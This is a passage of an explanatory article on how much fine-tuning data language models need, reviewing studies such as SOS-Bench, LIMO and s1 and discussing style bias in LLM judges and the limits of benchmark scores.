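For Llama-3-8B on maths, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The formula gives 35.5% for 100 examples and 48.0% for 1,000, close to the measured 46.5%. The next table uses the researchers' constants for the same model on each task. Conifer and Dolly are alternative training sets for following instructions. Conifer's prompts contain detailed constraints like those in the test, while Dolly's are ordinary requests.

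| Task | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Gain from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 35.5% | 48.0% | 35% |
| Two-step questions | 20.9% | 28.1% | 34% |
| Coding | 33.0% | 36.4% | 10% |
| Following instructions (Conifer) | 45.7% | 55.5% | 21% |
| Following instructions (Dolly) | 38.5% | 42.9% | 12% |

The gains in the last column are relative, so 35% means accuracy is 1.35 times as high. A thousand examples leave a lot of room for improvement on maths, while the next 9,000 add less than four points on coding. Data quality also matters. According to the fitted curves, 100 Conifer examples help more than 1,000 Dolly examples.

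The curves are approximate. The curve for two-step questions predicts 28.1% at 1,000 examples, but the model tuned on that many scored 36%. A power law also gives zero accuracy for zero examples, although base models can answer some questions without tuning. The evidence that accuracy keeps rising is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

The researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error to find out what improved. Most of the improvement in format came with the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. These results support part of the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, since a model picks up the expected style very quickly, but they contradict the idea that it has little left to learn afterwards, at least for these tasks.

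Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether tuned models could use facts from after their pretraining. They wrote two-step questions about 100 recent news events and put the relevant event in the prompt. The base model answered 34% correctly, a model tuned on LIMA's examples 48%, and a model tuned on 2,700 questions and answers that demonstrated two-step reasoning 71%. LIMA's examples probably helped the model use the text in the prompt, but training on the relevant kind of reasoning helped much more.

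### SOS-Bench

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) checked judges' rankings against their SOS-Bench, a much larger collection of 152,380 questions from 19 existing benchmarks. It has separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. World knowledge includes maths, reasoning and a harder version of MMLU. The instruction-following tests use requests whose results a program can check, and the safety tests cover social bias, toxic language and harmful requests. About 85% of the questions concern safety, and only 740 measure instruction following.

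The judged test was Arena-Hard-Auto, in which one GPT-4 model compares answers to 500 prompts with those of an older GPT-4 model. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B tuned on each of three instruction sets, before and after preference training with DPO.

| Training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 (330,000 examples) | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
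| Tülu 2 and DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| UltraChat (200,000) | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat and DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| Magpie (450,000) | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie and DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

Before DPO, the judge ranked the three models in the opposite order from the instruction-following and safety tests. DPO more than doubled the Magpie model's score from the judge, lowered its world-knowledge score by 1.8 points, and raised its safety score by five points.

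Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges' preferences do not correlate with these concrete measures, but their comparison of eight leading models is less decisive. Correlations between rankings by judges or voters and two collections of fixed-answer tests ranged from 0.40 to 0.68. With only eight models, the true correlation behind a measured 0.40 could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive.

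They also asked judges to grade each answer on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, a model's style score had a correlation of 0.999 with its overall score, compared with 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. Style may determine the verdict, or judges may form a general impression first and then base the style grade on it. The second explanation fits the researchers' analysis of individual grades, in which style, completeness and correctness mostly rose and fell together. It also fits the fact that the highest-ranked 8B model wrote verbose and blandly polite answers, even though the researchers' definition of good style discouraged long lists and formulaic introductions.

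Editing that model's answers gave clearer evidence about how the judge weighs errors. The researchers changed one important fact in each answer by hand. For other versions, they told GPT-4o-mini to make the answers repetitive, concise or sarcastic but not to change the facts. GPT-4o-mini then judged all the versions.

| Change to the answers | Fall in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
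| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Much more concise | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalized a factual error far less than brevity, even though its instructions asked for concise answers. However, the edits differed in size. Sarcasm affected almost every sentence, while the published example of a factual error reverses one piece of advice in a long technical answer. The prompt for making answers concise also told the editing model to remove "helpful tips", so some of the 63% was probably a fair penalty for lost content. Still, a fluent model with gaps in its knowledge would be expected to make small errors inside long answers, and the judge mostly did not penalize them.

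Feuer and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from the LIMA paper about the amount of tuning data. Across the public instruction sets they compared, larger and more varied sets were associated with higher scores in all three categories, especially instruction following. Size predicted these scores better than the method of selecting examples did. The judge's score was the only one that did not follow the pattern.

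This comparison cannot isolate the effect of size, because the sets also differ in source, subject and quality. Jha and colleagues compared random subsets of a single source with the full source and found that the full source brought little or no benefit. Feuer and colleagues also trained their Llama models for at most two passes over the data, which may be too little training for a set of a thousand examples. Zhao and colleagues used 15 passes for LIMA's examples. In Feuer and colleagues' results, size alone was not enough. A model tuned on 400,000 maths examples scored 3.3 on maths, while Meta's general assistant, tuned on about three million varied examples, scored 13.8.

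### Competition maths from 817 examples

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of tuning on a small dataset, using questions with fixed answers. It tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 maths problems with detailed solutions. It then compared the result with the same model tuned on about 100,000 examples from either NuminaMath or OpenThoughts. NuminaMath contains ordinary worked solutions, while OpenThoughts contains solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length and checks its work before answering.

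| Test | Starting model | NuminaMath (100,000) | OpenThoughts (114,000) | LIMO (817) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 16.5 | 6.5 | 50.2 | 57.1 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 79.4 | 59.2 | 80.6 | 94.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 48.0 | 25.8 | 42.9 | 66.7 |
| GradeSchool (elementary maths in Chinese) | 56.7 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 76.2 |
| Average of ten tests | 49.9 | 32.3 | 58.3 | 72.8 |

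Style bias in a judge cannot explain these scores, because rule-based checks marked the numerical answers and a language model graded more complicated answers only for correctness. Scores also improved on tests in Chinese, although none of the training problems were in Chinese.

Ye and colleagues emphasise that LIMO scored an average of 40.5 points higher than a model trained on 100 times as much data. That model was trained on NuminaMath, which made it worse than the starting model. LIMO's gains of 22.9 points over the starting model and 14.5 over the OpenThoughts model are still large. On AIME, the kind of solution seems to matter more than the number of examples, since the OpenThoughts model scored nearly 44 points higher than the NuminaMath model and only seven lower than LIMO.

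One scoring detail may have helped LIMO. Its longest answers sometimes ended in repetition, and the researchers then extracted the most likely final answer from the text. They describe doing this only for LIMO. If they did not do the same for the other models, part of LIMO's lead would come from more lenient scoring.

AIME also has fewer than 50 problems, and older problems often end up in training data. GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's code page, reports a score of 44.6 on the 2025 exam, which took place too late to be in the training set. This is lower than the 2024 score, though the difference could come from the particular problems in each exam. It is still far above the starting model's score on the 2024 exam.

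The result depended on more than the 817 examples. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and used several strong models to discard the easier ones and write many of the candidate solutions. The model they tuned was already an assistant rather than a base model, and its developers had trained it on a large amount of mathematics. When the researchers used the same 817 examples to tune Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size with weaker maths training, it reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, so the examples were not sufficient by themselves. Ye and colleagues take this as support for their view that a few good demonstrations draw out an ability that the model already has from pretraining.

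### Reasoning or its surface form

After tuning on the LIMO examples, the model writes much more, pauses to question its own steps and uses words such as "wait" and "maybe". Ye and colleagues also tuned models on 500 problems whose solutions they had sorted into five levels of quality. Models tuned on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than those tuned on the worst. But the best solutions also explained and checked more, and the models tuned on better solutions wrote longer answers, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of better reasoning in the examples from that of a habit of working for longer.

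For maths, that habit may be the useful lesson. A model that checks a calculation can correct it, and only correct results score points against the answer key. Longer answers then score higher because more of them are right, not because the extra detail persuades a judge.

A similar project, *s1* (2025), selected 1,000 questions from a collection of 59,000 and tuned a model on reasoning that a Google model had written for them. Its developers also controlled how long the model reasoned, either by cutting it off at a maximum length or by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. Accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning, a pattern called test-time scaling.

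*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same kind of curve whether or not a model had trained on another model's reasoning. Most or all of the curve came from the maximum length. Any model that needs several steps will do worse if interrupted early, so its accuracy will rise as the limit is relaxed. This does not explain the tuned model's accuracy at full length, but it means that test-time scaling is poor evidence that a thousand examples taught the model to use extra time well.

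Other work suggests that surface changes account for part of what training an assistant adds. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the superficial part of that training and added it to base models. This reproduced most of the gains in safety, but the models still did worse than fully trained assistants on school maths and TruthfulQA. These results agree with the error counts of Raghavendra and colleagues, in which format improved first and reasoning took more data.

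### What benchmark scores miss

Form can still affect scores on tests with answer keys. Feuer and colleagues tested the same tuned models with different chat templates, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. A Mistral-7B model scored 14.1, 11.8 or 3.8 on LiveBench, one of the collections in SOS-Bench, depending only on the template. A Llama-3-8B model ranged from 12.5 to 22.8. Differences this large could easily hide an effect of tuning data or be mistaken for one.

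Multiple-choice tests avoid much of the length and style bias because the model doesn't have to write an answer. In the benchmarks that Jha and colleagues used, the program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as its choice. The resulting score gives little evidence of whether the model can write a letter or follow a request. Tuning MPT-30B on LIMA's examples raised its average by only one point, from 42.9 to 43.9, although it turned a model that continues text into one that answers questions. Most users would notice that change immediately, and a judge would be right to reward it.

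The same limitation applies to Wang and colleagues' Flan V2 and ShareGPT models, which had nearly equal MMLU scores but very different win rates. Two models with equal exam scores can differ in usefulness, and even when a judge prefers the model with the lower score, style may not be the only reason.

A high score also needs careful interpretation, because the ability may have come from pretraining. LIMO's 57.1% on AIME is a real improvement in the tuned model's performance, but an older Qwen model failed with the same examples, so they cannot be relied on to produce that improvement in other models.

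The firmest conclusions come from measuring preference and correctness on the same answers, as Raghavendra and colleagues did with maths. Researchers could do the same for LIMA's factual test prompts by counting how often the preferred answer contained more errors.
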